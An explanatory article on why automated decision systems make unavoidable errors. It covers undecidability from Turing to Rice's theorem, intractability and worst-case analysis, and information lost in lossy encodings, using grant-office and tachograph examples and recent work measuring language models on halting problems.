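# Unavoidable error in automated judgement: undecidability, intractability and lossy representation

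## What makes an error unavoidable

Automated judgement is the use of a computer program to answer a question about a case, such as whether a household qualifies for a grant, whether a lorry driver broke the rest rules, or whether a piece of software can crash. Most causes of error in these programs can be remedied, but three are harder to remedy. For some questions, no algorithm gives the correct answer in every case. For others, a correct algorithm exists but would take longer than anyone can wait. Sometimes the record the program works from also omits the facts that would settle the case. The basic theory of all three limits dates from between 1936 and the 1970s, and it applies to hand-coded rules as much as to neural networks.

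### Cases, encodings and answers

An office that pays heating grants might use a program to decide who qualifies. An applicant fills in a paper form, a scanner turns the form into a record of numbers and ticked boxes, and the program applies the grant rules to the record and prints yes or no. A judgement problem is a set of possible cases together with the correct answer to each. Here the cases are the possible households, and the correct answer for each is the one the rules really give for that household. Mathematicians call a judgement problem a "decision problem", which Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, describes as a family of questions with yes-or-no answers. The program is an algorithm, a fixed list of instructions that a machine can carry out. Formally, its input is a finite string of 0s and 1s that specifies the case to decide.

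Encoding turns a household into a string. Poonen leaves the details of the encoding open because a machine could convert between any two reasonable encodings of, say, a polynomial, each of which describes the polynomial completely. But ticked boxes don't describe a household completely, so whoever chose the boxes has already settled part of the outcome.

An error is a definite answer that differs from the correct one. Silence is not an error, and neither is abstention, an explicit refusal to give a definite answer, such as "refer to a caseworker". Many offices want no abstentions, so they impose a forced answer, the requirement that a system give a definite answer to every case. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) formally distinguishes systems that can abstain from those that can't. It defines an ordinary AI as an algorithm whose outputs are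 all answers, and an "I don't know" AI as one that has that phrase as an extra output. Even an ordinary AI can fail to answer by running forever, so a forced answer also requires that the system always finish.

### Three limits

A judgement problem is undecidable if no algorithm halts with the correct answer on every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop running. Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, a paper that explains mathematical logic to lawyers, imagine a program that computes tax returns. Before relying on it, a tax authority would like to know that it always stops and prints an amount. Someone may be able to prove this for one particular program, but no checking program can settle the matter for all programs.

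A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle, but every algorithm that solves it takes too long to be feasible on large cases. As an example, Joosten and Montoya García invent a divorce law under which the court values every item a couple owns and then divides the items so that the two shares differ by as little as possible. With n items there are 2ⁿ ways to share them out. For a thousand items, that number has 302 digits, while the number of seconds since the Big Bang has 18. The number of possibilities does not rule out a shortcut. For a large class of such problems, called NP-hard, the case against a shortcut rests on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Most theorists believe it, but nobody has proved it.

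A lossy encoding is a representation from which the original case cannot always be recovered. One example is the record kept by a tachograph, which logs a lorry driver's hours. The device records activity every second, but European law on driving hours works in minutes, so the software gives each minute a single label, usually for the longest unbroken activity. A minute of continuous driving can leave the same record as a minute with 31 seconds of driving and 29 of rest (a collision). Joosten and Montoya García describe an artificial five-hour pattern of stops and starts that counts as five hours of rest by one clock and five hours of driving by another clock 27 seconds apart. An inspector who has only the record of rest cannot tell this driver from one who rested for five hours.

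In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) class this kind of loss as "indistinguishability" and point out that more data of the same sort cannot repair it. Undecidability and intractability fall under separate categories. The two remaining categories cover generalising from limited experience and trading off conflicting goals.

### Bugs, bad data, chance and disputes

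Errors are unavoidable under a given set of conditions if every program working under those conditions makes errors somewhere. The conditions include the cases, the encoding, the time allowed and the requirement to give an answer. Changing one of them may remove the errors. For example, if the heating form has no box for a medical condition that affects entitlement, no program can get all the affected households right, but the office can add a box to the form.

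A programmer can fix a bug without redesigning the form that collects the data. If the rule covers people aged 65 or under and the program tests for "under 65", the programmer can correct that line without causing errors elsewhere. Bad data can also be corrected, at least in principle, whether a scanner has read a 1 as a 7 or developers have trained a system on records that contain too few people of some group. *Trust Is Not Enough*, an opinion article on accountability in Communications of the ACM, describes a subtler case, in which developers use the cost of medical care as a stand-in for medical need and so carry past underinvestment in African American communities' healthcare into new decisions. This case is close to lossy encoding, since a record of costs may not contain the information needed to determine medical need.

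Randomness in the world sets a minimum error rate. The same article mentions radioactive decay and suggests that some social processes are random in a comparable way. Even the best forecaster will sometimes be wrong about such events, but this error comes from the randomness of the events and is unrelated to the limits of what algorithms can compute.

Sometimes people disagree about what the right answer is. Suppose a traffic rule lowers the speed limit in an industrial area when it rains. Instruments can measure a truck's speed and position, but somebody has to judge whether fine droplets hanging in the air count as rain, and the program will treat that judgement as fact. A real European rule lets drivers extend their daily driving to ten hours at most twice a week, but it doesn't specify which week a ten-hour stint from Sunday evening to Monday morning belongs to. According to Joosten and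 Montoya García, different tachograph readers allocate such stints differently, and some have an option to use the allocation that minimises the fine. Until somebody settles the rule, there is no correct allocation, so the judgement problem is incomplete and the software cannot get it wrong. Joosten and Montoya García think such problems are much more common in automated legal decisions than fundamental limits are, which is plausible, though they give no counts.

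Sorting errors this way matters for assigning blame. Communications of the ACM uses "scapegoating" to mean attributing harmful errors to the statistics of a system or the randomness of the world, so that nobody has to answer for them. A developer who claims that an error was unavoidable should be able to name the limit and the conditions that made it so, rather than just cite a theorem from 1936.

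### The order of quantifiers

An undecidability theorem has this form: for every algorithm, there is a case on which it fails. Many people hear a different sentence, that there is a case on which every algorithm fails. The two differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is" (the quantifiers, in logic), but the difference is large. Every clerk in the heating office may have misjudged some form at some time without there being a single form that all of them misjudged. In symbols, with A for an algorithm and x for a case:

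- ∀A ∃x: A fails on x. This is true of every undecidable problem.
- ∃x ∀A: A fails on x. This is false of every problem whose answers are yes or no.

No single yes-or-no case can defeat every program. If one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no", one of them is right about that case. Teaching notes from Iowa State University point out that, for one specific program, one of these two trivial deciders is correct about whether it halts, even if nobody knows which. Poonen concludes that one cannot speak of a single yes-or-no question as undecidable in this sense. Whether P equals NP is such a question. A one-line program that answers it correctly exists, but knowing this doesn't tell us the answer.

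The same trick works for any finite set of cases. An appendix to *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper, explains that ν cases have 2^ν possible lists of yes-or-no answers, one of which is correct, and a program can read its answers off the correct list. The heating form has a fixed number of boxes and so a finite number of possible records. Once the rules fix an answer for each record, the problem is decidable, although the list might be far too long for anyone to write down. An undecidable problem needs infinitely many cases, such as all computer programs or all mathematical statements.

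Patching a program does not get around the theorem. Adding a line with the right answer for a case where the program fails creates a new algorithm, and the theorem guarantees that the new one also fails on some case. Each program must fail on infinitely many cases, because otherwise a finite list of exceptions would complete it. This is also why undecidability is harder to prove than decidability. As the newsletter essay *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* explains, one working program shows that a problem is decidable, while a proof of undecidability has to rule out every possible program.

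A similar slip can appear in published work on intractability. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues presented a proof that building human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof shows only that for any learning procedure there is some source of data from which it cannot feasibly learn. To reach its conclusion, the proof would also have to show that human behaviour is such a source, and it doesn't. Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing human behaviour with the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. The same mathematics would then imply that learning to classify those pictures is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do so years ago. The objection looks decisive against the proof, but, as Guerzhoy acknowledges, it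 leaves open whether learning human-like behaviour is tractable.

### Worst cases and error rates

A proof that some case defeats an algorithm is a worst-case result, and does not show how often such cases occur. The error rate measures this. It is the share of cases a system gets wrong, weighted by how often each case arises, and the weights depend on who sends in the forms. In *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, Roughgarden (2020) calls the assumption behind worst-case analysis the "Murphy's Law" data model, in which an adversary examines the algorithm and then chooses the input on which it performs worst. Roughgarden finds this paranoid outside security applications, but it may be about right for an office whose applicants know the program and gain from fooling it.

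The divorce law is a good illustration, but the problem it poses is usually easier than its inventors suggest. Suppose the thousand items are worth a million euros altogether, each valued in whole euros. Instead of checking all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ divisions, a program can keep a list of the totals that one partner's share could reach, from zero to a million, and update it item by item. This takes around a billion simple steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The problem becomes hard again when the valuations have very many digits, but this is rare for furniture. Machine learning offers another example. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) restates a 1992 theorem of Blum and Rivest that even deciding whether a network with two hidden units can fit a given set of examples is NP-hard, and adds that this does not make every practical instance of training hard.

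Even the halting problem can be decided for most programs in some models of computation. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) proved this for a common textbook model of a computer, whose memory is a tape with a left-hand end. A fast algorithm decides halting for a share of these programs that approaches 100% as programs grow. The proof relies on the fact that almost every randomly chosen program runs off the end of the tape before doing anything interesting, so it does not work for a tape that is endless in both directions.

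The share of cases an algorithm gets wrong or leaves unanswered on the same undecidable question can be near zero or well above it, depending on how the programs are written down. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) study programming languages that are as compact as any other, up to a fixed number of extra symbols. They show that in these languages, for every algorithm, this share stays above some positive level however long the programs get. Hamkins and Miasnikov show that one can always recode an undecidable problem, without making it any easier in principle, so that the hard cases are a vanishing share of the total. Their example is C++, where almost all programs are trivial if texts with syntax errors count as programs.

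An error rate therefore needs either an assumption about the cases or a measurement. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay assume a probability distribution over running times and compute a cut-off after which the chance that a program still running will ever stop is as small as one likes. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) measured error rates by giving language models 2,328 programs from a software-verification competition and asking whether each one stops on all possible inputs. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had an F1 score of 0.98 on the programs that stop and 0.97 on those that may not. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Turing's theorem is consistent with such scores but does not imply them. The scores apply only to that collection of programs, and the models did worse as the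 code got longer.

### What each limit leaves open

A system that reaches one of the limits can give a wrong answer, no answer or a late answer, or its owners can restrict it to a narrower set of cases. Which of these options are useful depends on the limit.

| Limit | Wrong answer | No answer | Late answer | Narrower set of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidable problem | Stop after a set time and guess; infinitely many errors remain | Decline, or run forever, on some cases | Helps in some cases, with no general way to compute how long to wait | Accept only programs whose loops all have a fixed limit, for example |
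| Intractable problem | Use a fast method that is wrong, or short of the best, on some cases | Decline at the deadline | Exact, but possibly after centuries | Accept only cases with helpful structure, such as modest valuations |
| Lossy encoding | Treat two different cases alike and get one wrong | Decline when the record fits both a yes and a no | No use, since waiting adds no facts | Accept only records that settle the answer |

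*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) examines a now common design in which a statistical model proposes candidate solutions and a strict checker tests each one, applied to the undecidable question of whether any solution exists. If the system has a budget of attempts, it always answers, and its "yes" is always right because the checker has accepted a solution. However, infinitely many of its "no" answers are wrong. If it has no budget and tries every candidate in turn, it eventually finds a solution whenever one exists, but runs forever when there is none. A better model finds more solutions within the same budget, but its "no" is still not reliable in general. "No" becomes reliable in a narrower class of cases, where it is known how far the search has to go.

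A system that abstains to avoid errors may leave solvable tasks unsolved. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. They prove that if people also trust such a system, meaning that they assume it is accurate, there are tasks that a human can easily and provably solve but the system cannot. The result depends on these strict definitions and, like the other theorems here, does not show how many such tasks an ordinary user would meet. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. The competition whose programs Sultan and colleagues used awards two points for correctly reporting that a program stops, nothing for "unknown", and minus 32 for reporting that a program stops when it may not. One such mistake cancels sixteen correct reports, which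 favours answering "unknown" when in doubt.

Requiring an answer in every case removes that choice. If the set of cases is also fixed, the system will answer some of them wrongly when the problem is undecidable or a lossy encoding hides the facts that decide them. When the problem is intractable, some answers will be wrong or late. Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. When a program hangs, Joosten and Montoya García expect its users to notice, get annoyed and restart it. A wrong refusal from the heating office looks the same as a correct one, so the applicant can detect it only by working out the right answer some other way.

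## 1936 to 1961: questions no algorithm always answers correctly

In 1928 the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann published a logic textbook that posed the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*. It asked for a mechanical method that determines whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid, meaning true however one interprets its symbols. First-order logic is the language of "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is", and mathematicians can write most of their axioms and theorems in it. With such a method, they could check whether a statement follows from a given list of axioms without having to find a proof. As Copeland recounts in *The Essential Turing* (2004), an edition of Alan Turing's papers, Hilbert compared a complete formal system for mathematics to "a supreme tribunal to decide fundamental questions".

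In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. His result left open whether a method could sort provable statements from unprovable ones. In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proved that no such method exists.

### What counts as a method

Church and Turing first had to define what counts as a method. Church used a notation for functions called the lambda calculus. Turing described an imaginary machine with an endless tape divided into squares and a scanner that reads one square at a time. The machine can print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and switch between a fixed number of internal states. A finite table lists what the machine does for each combination of state and symbol. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever,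 with a blank square after each digit.

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated by following written rules. Turing argued that his machines could work out anything such a person could, given unlimited time and paper. This claim, the Church–Turing thesis, has no mathematical proof, because "following written rules" is not a mathematical notion, but the evidence for it is strong. Turing proved that his definition and Church's cover the same functions. According to Copeland, Gödel found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" but accepted Turing's.

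Turing also designed a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine whose table is written on its tape. In 1947 a new colleague, Donald Davies, found several programming errors in the published design. Turing was annoyed and told Davies that they didn't matter because the design was right in principle. He had a point, since Davies later fixed the errors without changing the theorems.

### A program that does the opposite

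In 1936, Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, among other things, whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. Textbooks usually credit him with proving that the halting problem is undecidable, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the word "halt" does not occur in his paper and that he meant his machines to run forever. It is easy to get from the printing problem to the halting problem, since one can change any program to print a special mark just before it stops. Stephen Kleene published the now familiar argument about halting in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in his 1958 textbook.

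The argument starts by assuming that a decider, D, exists. Given the text of any program p and any input x, D always finishes and prints either "halts" or "runs forever".

1. Write a program q that takes the text of a program p as its input.
2. Have q run D to find out whether p halts when p's input is p's own text.
3. If D prints "halts", q enters an endless loop. If D prints "runs forever", q stops.
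4. Run q on the text of q. If D prints "halts" for this case, q loops forever. If D prints "runs forever", q stops. D is wrong either way.

The argument works for every D, so no program decides halting. A program can take its own text as input, as when a word counter counts the words in its own source file. For example, a crude D might print "runs forever" for any program whose text contains an endless loop, and "halts" for all others. Step 3 of q contains an endless loop, so D prints "runs forever", and q stops at once.

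A D that avoids wrong answers might give no answer for q and keep computing forever. Then q also runs forever, because it is waiting for D's answer. D has made no mistake, but anyone who knows that D never gives a wrong answer can work out the answer it failed to give.

Turing knew that a short proof of this kind would work for his own problem, but feared it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". His published proof uses a machine H that gets stuck. Suppose a method can tell which machines print infinitely many digits. H goes through all machines in order, uses the method to pick out the ones that do, and prints the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second, and so on. H would then print infinitely many digits itself, so it must eventually pick out its own description. The next digit it has to print is the one it is already computing, so it imitates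 itself forever and prints nothing more. This contradiction shows that the method cannot exist. Whether a machine keeps producing output also matters in practice because, as Copeland notes, cash machine networks and air traffic control systems are meant never to stop.

### Reduction

Once one problem is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by reduction, a computable translation of one problem into another that preserves the answers. If every halting question can be translated into a question of type B, an algorithm for B would also decide halting, so there is no algorithm for B. Translating in the other direction, from B into halting, would show only that B is no harder than halting, which is also true of many easy problems.

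Turing settled Hilbert and Ackermann's problem by a reduction. He translated each machine M into a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when M ever prints a 0. The formula's premises describe the blank tape, the starting state and M's table, and its conclusion is that a 0 appears somewhere. If M prints a 0, it does so after finitely many steps, and one can write those steps out as a proof. Conversely, if the formula is provable, it is true under every interpretation, including the one that describes M, so M prints a 0. Gödel had shown in 1930 that the provable formulas of first-order logic are exactly the valid ones. A method for deciding validity would therefore determine which machines ever print a 0, and Turing had already proved that no method can do this.

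### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral thesis, Henry Gordon Rice proved that almost every question about what programs do is undecidable. The theorem covers properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose the office that pays heating grants wants a checker for the software that suppliers offer it. The checker should determine whether a program approves at least one household. Let G be a program that does, such as the one now in use. To find out whether some program a halts on an input x, write a new program t that works as follows:

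1. Read a household's record and set it aside.
2. Run a on x and throw away anything it prints.
3. Run G on the household's record and print G's answer.

If a halts on x, t always reaches the third step and gives the same answers as G, so it approves at least one household. If a runs forever, t hangs on every record and approves nobody. The checker's answer for t would therefore show whether a halts on x. No algorithm can determine this for every a and x, so the checker the office wants cannot exist.

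The proof works for any behavioural property that G has and a program that always hangs lacks. A program that always hangs does have some properties, such as never approving a household with an income above €60,000. For these, the proof works if G is a program that lacks the property and the verdict is reversed. The grant form has a finite number of possible records, but that doesn't help because the cases are now programs, and there are infinitely many of those.

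The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length or whether it contains a forbidden instruction. It also does not cover whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given record, which one can find out by running it. Sultan and colleagues list memory safety as one of the properties the theorem makes undecidable. The theorem does not strictly apply to memory safety, which depends on what happens during a run and not just on the output, but a similar reduction shows that it is undecidable. People also cite the theorem in arguments about certifying AI programs.

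### What a user can confirm

A property is confirmable if some procedure eventually outputs yes for every case that has it and never for one that lacks it. Halting is confirmable, because a procedure can run the program and output yes when it stops. Running forever is not confirmable, because if it were, one could run the procedures for halting and for running forever side by side, one step of each at a time. One of them would eventually output yes, and that would decide the halting problem.

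This affects which errors a user can notice. If a checker wrongly reports that a program runs forever, a patient user will eventually see it stop. But no amount of waiting exposes a wrong report that a program halts, because the program may still be about to finish. *CWM (2025)*, a paper on a language model for code, notes a further difficulty in determining whether a program stops on all inputs, which is that nobody can feasibly try them all. With unlimited memory and infinitely many inputs, neither answer can be confirmed, because confirming a yes involves checking infinitely many runs and confirming a no involves showing that one run never ends.

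Some answers have a certificate, which is finite evidence that a simple procedure can check. For a program that halts, the number of steps it takes is enough. For a program that runs forever, the certificate may be a proof that the program returns to an earlier state and so repeats. But no system of certificates covers every program that runs forever. If one did, a computer could confirm that any such program runs forever by trying all possible certificates until it found a valid one, and no general method of confirming this exists.

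Even where certificates exist, they can be harder to produce than correct answers. When a language model reported that a program might never stop, Sultan and colleagues also required it to supply a graph of the program's states containing a cycle that a run could follow forever. A separate tool then checked the graph. Only 41% of GPT-5's correct reports of this kind came with a graph that passed, compared with 27% for the older GPT-4o. Neither model made formatting mistakes, so the graphs failed because of their content. A user who accepted only reports whose graphs passed would have discarded most of GPT-5's correct ones.

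### Undecidable problems and their decidable relatives

Many undecidable problems have close relatives that an algorithm can decide.

| Subject | Undecidable | Decidable |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Do two programs give the same output for every input? | Do two machines with a fixed, finite memory, which read their input once, accept the same inputs? |
| Viruses | Does this program ever copy itself into other programs? | Does this file contain a pattern from a list of known viruses? |
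| Logic | Is this formula of first-order logic valid? | Is this formula valid, if it contains only simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not"? |
| Arithmetic | Is this statement about addition and multiplication of whole numbers true? | Is this statement true, if it involves addition but no multiplication of variables? |
| Planning | With only partial information about the situation, is there a plan of any length whose chance of success exceeds a given level? | Is there such a plan with at most 20 steps? |

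The halting problem reduces to program equivalence, because a program that runs a on x and then prints 0 is equivalent to one that just prints 0 exactly when a halts on x. A company that rewrites its old payroll software therefore cannot buy a tool that always determines whether the new version pays everyone the same, although it may well be able to prove this for its own two programs.

Fred Cohen, who did early research on computer viruses in the 1980s, applied the program that does the opposite of what is predicted to virus detectors. If a detector always gives a verdict on whether a program spreads, an attacker can write a program that runs the detector on itself, does nothing if the verdict is "virus", and spreads if the verdict is "harmless", so either verdict is wrong. This worst case matters in practice because virus writers can obtain the detectors and have a reason to look for their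 mistakes. Searching for known patterns is decidable, but it misses viruses whose patterns are not yet listed.

Planning under uncertainty becomes undecidable when there is no limit on the length of the plan. For example, a robot might have to reach a charging point without working sensors, when every move has some chance of going wrong. An algorithm can calculate the probability that a given list of moves will get the robot there, and it can try longer and longer lists until it finds one with a high enough probability. If such a list exists, this search will find it. But Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always tell when there is no such list. If plans are limited to 20 moves, the problem is decidable because there are finitely many lists to check, though there may be a great many.

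The arithmetic of addition is the best-known decidable case. Mojżesz Presburger, a student in Warsaw, showed in 1929 that an algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers that uses only addition, comparison and the vocabulary of first-order logic. The algorithm removes "there is" and "for every" one at a time. For example, "there is a y such that x = y + y" becomes "x is divisible by 2", which no longer mentions y. At the end only particular numbers remain, and the algorithm can check them directly. If a grant scheme uses only thresholds, sums and fixed percentages with a fixed rounding rule, this algorithm can determine whether any household would lose money by earning one euro more. Allowing variables to be multiplied by each other makes the problem undecidable, because statements can then describe the runs of arbitrary programs. Decidable problems can still take a long time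 to solve. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that every algorithm for Presburger's arithmetic takes doubly exponential time on some statements.

### False alarms or misses

A program analyser checks other programs for faults, such as the possibility of a crash. Suppose it must report either "can crash" or "cannot crash" for every program. It will make mistakes because the question is undecidable, but its designers have some choice over which kind. If it reports "cannot crash" only when it has found a proof, it never misses a fault but raises false alarms. If it reports "can crash" only when it has made the program crash in a test, it raises no false alarms but misses faults. Eliminating one kind of mistake still leaves infinitely many of the other.

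A common technique that can cause false alarms is to keep only the range of values each variable can take. If x is always either −1 or 1, the analyser records that x lies between −1 and 1. It then warns that dividing by x might mean dividing by zero, although x is never zero. A more precise analyser could store the two values separately, which would remove this alarm but use more memory and time. It would still fail on other programs, such as one that searches for an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors and crashes on finding one. Whether that program can crash depends on whether such a number exists, a question mathematicians were asking centuries before computers.

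Programmers put up with false alarms every day. In many languages the compiler rejects any program that appears to add a number to a piece of text, even if the faulty line never runs. The programmer then has to rewrite the line, which is usually a minor nuisance. For an analyser that examines finished software, the better choice depends on how serious each mistake is. In the contest that Sultan and colleagues used, an analyser loses 16 points for wrongly reporting that a program may run forever, half the penalty for wrongly reporting that it always stops.

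### Real computers are finite

Turing's machines have endless tapes, but every real computer has limited memory, so a natural objection is that the theorem is irrelevant in practice. A computer with fixed memory and no outside input has a finite number N of possible states, and each state determines the next. A program still running after N steps must have been in the same state twice, so it will repeat itself forever. Running a program for N steps is therefore enough to decide whether it halts.

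This is correct, and it is useful for small devices. The controller of a simple lift might have 20 bits of memory and so about a million possible states, which a checker can examine one by one. But every extra bit doubles the number of states. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, pointed out in 1967 that for a machine with a million two-state parts, the number of states is larger than a 1 followed by 300,000 zeros. A million bits is 125 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo.

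The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, implies that no general shortcut can replace running the program. Roughly, the theorem is that algorithms given sufficiently more time can decide more problems. The proof again uses a program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Suppose a checker E determines whether a program whose text has n characters halts within 2ⁿ steps when given its own text, and E itself needs far fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Now q, built as before but with E in place of D, runs on its own text. If E prints "yes", q loops forever. If E prints "no", q stops immediately, having used little more time than E did, well under 2ⁿ steps. E is wrong in both cases.

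A correct checker must therefore sometimes take about as long as running the program would. For a text of 300 characters, 2ⁿ is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This result does not rest on an unproved conjecture, unlike the usual argument that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms. Because real computers are finite, the halting problem for them is intractable rather than undecidable, but an answer may still take too long to be useful.

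### Whether people escape the limit

On 20 February 1947 Turing gave a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, an electronic computer he was helping to design. Near the end of the typescript, catalogued in his archive as *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, he considered an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine. The objection was that no machine can always tell provable formulas from unprovable ones, so a machine built for the job must sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods and ought eventually to reach a decision about any formula.

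Turing replied that the comparison was unfair, because people forgive mathematicians who blunder when trying new techniques but give the machine no second chance. The machine, he said, could be made to give an occasional wrong answer where it would otherwise give no answer. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", he concluded, adding that the theorems have no bearing on how much intelligence a fallible machine may show. His first claim goes further than the mathematics. The theorems imply that a machine which is never wrong must leave some questions unanswered, and whether such a machine could still be intelligent depends on what "intelligent" means. His second claim is right, because undecidability alone does not fix an error rate.

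In a 1950 article on whether machines can think, Turing returned to the subject under the name "the mathematical objection". For any machine, he wrote, one can construct a question about a related machine that it will answer wrongly or not at all. He replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits, and that people give wrong answers too often to be pleased when a machine does. Besides, a person who finds a question that one machine gets wrong has beaten only that machine, and another may answer the same question correctly. The order of quantifiers matters here again, because the result gives a question for each machine, not a single question that defeats every machine.

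The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas revived the objection in 1961, using Gödel's theorem. A machine that proves statements of arithmetic follows some formal system F. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, there is a true statement G that F cannot prove. Lucas claimed that a human mathematician can see that G is true, and so can do something the machine cannot. He argued that the same holds for every machine, so the human mind is not a machine.

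The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books of 1989 and 1994, and one version uses halting. Suppose mathematicians follow some procedure A, which never makes a mistake, to establish that certain programs run forever. Then one can construct a program that runs forever but for which A gives no answer, much like the program q that waits for a cautious D. Anyone who knows that A never makes a mistake can see that this program runs forever. Penrose concluded that mathematicians are not following any procedure that they could know to be free of mistakes, and suggested that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate.

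The usual reply is that Lucas and Penrose assume too much about what people know. A mathematician can prove only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can generally prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this point in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument. People can be confident that a short list of axioms is consistent, but a system that captured everything a mathematician could ever prove would be far too complicated for anyone to be sure. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that we can conclude at most that, if we are machines, we cannot find out which ones. Penrose's wording allows for this, but his theory of the brain requires a stronger conclusion.

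Lucas expected the reply that people are inconsistent. He answered that human inconsistencies are slips, which people correct when they notice them. That is fair, but a computer program can also revise its conclusions, and one that does so need not accept every consequence of a fixed list of axioms. Max Newman, the mathematician who had taught Turing logic, had already made another reply in a discussion at Manchester in 1949. According to the notes, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, he told the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi that Gödel's unprovable statements follow a definite rule, so a machine can produce them too. Lucas answered this kind of reply by saying that a machine with the extra rule is a new machine, with a new unprovable statement of its own. But showing that each machine has a statement it cannot prove doesn't show that people are free of such limits.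 In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone else can see is true but Lucas cannot assert without contradicting himself.

Most logicians consider the Lucas–Penrose argument a failure, and the objection about consistency seems enough to defeat it. Its failure does not prove that people are machines. But the outcome matters little for automated judgement. Even a mind that no program could imitate might misjudge ordinary cases more often than a program does, and finding out would require measuring both error rates. A caseworker who decides heating grants strictly by the rulebook does the job of a computer in the 1936 sense, so the theorems apply to that work whether a person or a machine does it.

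## 1948 to 1961: what is lost when a case is encoded

The theorems of 1936 assume a machine that receives a complete description of each case. A program that decides heating grants has only a record of the household, and if the record leaves out a fact that matters, neither more time nor a better algorithm will supply it. The theory of this limit grew out of telephone and telegraph engineering. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published most of it in 1948, and Robert Fano of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon added an inequality that gives the minimum error rate for a given amount of missing information.

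### More cases than codes

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set aside what messages mean. The engineer's task is to build equipment that works for any message in a set of possible messages. A relay with two positions stores one bit. N such relays have 2ᴺ possible states, so they can distinguish at most 2ᴺ messages.

Suppose a scanner stores each handwritten digit in three bits. Three bits have eight states and there are ten digits, so at least two digits must share a code, which is called a collision. The designer can choose which digits collide but cannot avoid collisions, so the encoding must be lossy.

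Compression does not always cause collisions. Shannon gives the example of a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Codes of equal length would need two bits per letter, but the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 use only 1.75 bits on average, and a reader can still recover every letter. The saving comes from giving more common letters shorter codes, and each letter still has its own code.

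Shannon also explained which faults can be reversed. A receiver can recover the original signal if the equipment always turns the same signal into the same result and never turns two different signals into the same result. For example, if a scanner stores every 6 as an 8 and every 8 as a 6, a program can swap them back. If the scanner stores both as a 6, no program can work out which ones were originally 8s.

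Many collisions are harmless. If the income limit for a heating grant is €30,000, rounding two households' incomes of €20,016 and €20,018 to the same figure loses information, but both households still qualify on income. A collision forces an error only when the two cases have different correct answers and the system has to give a definite answer to both.

### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose an office has 100 files, 60 containing a 6 and 40 containing an 8, and the encoder gives both digits the same code. A program or person sees only the code and has to say which digit was on the paper. If this reader always treats the same input in the same way, it must give the same answer for all 100 files. It is right for 60 files if it answers "6" and for 40 if it answers "8", so it cannot exceed 60% accuracy.

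The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Sort the cases into groups, so that all the cases in a group have the same code.
2. Within a group, the reader gives one answer. It is right only about the cases for which that answer is correct.
3. The reader therefore does best by giving the commonest correct answer in each group.
4. Add up the cases it gets right in this way and divide by the total number of cases.

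Let n be the number of cases and n(c, y) the number with code c and correct answer y. Accuracy is then at most (1/n) Σ_c max_y n(c, y). *Can LLMs Recover Visual Evidence Lost to Token Compression?* (Lin, Parker and colleagues, 2026) states this ceiling for language models that answer questions about compressed images. If the office adds another 100 files that all read 1, and 1 has its own code, the ceiling rises to (60 + 100)/200, or 80%.

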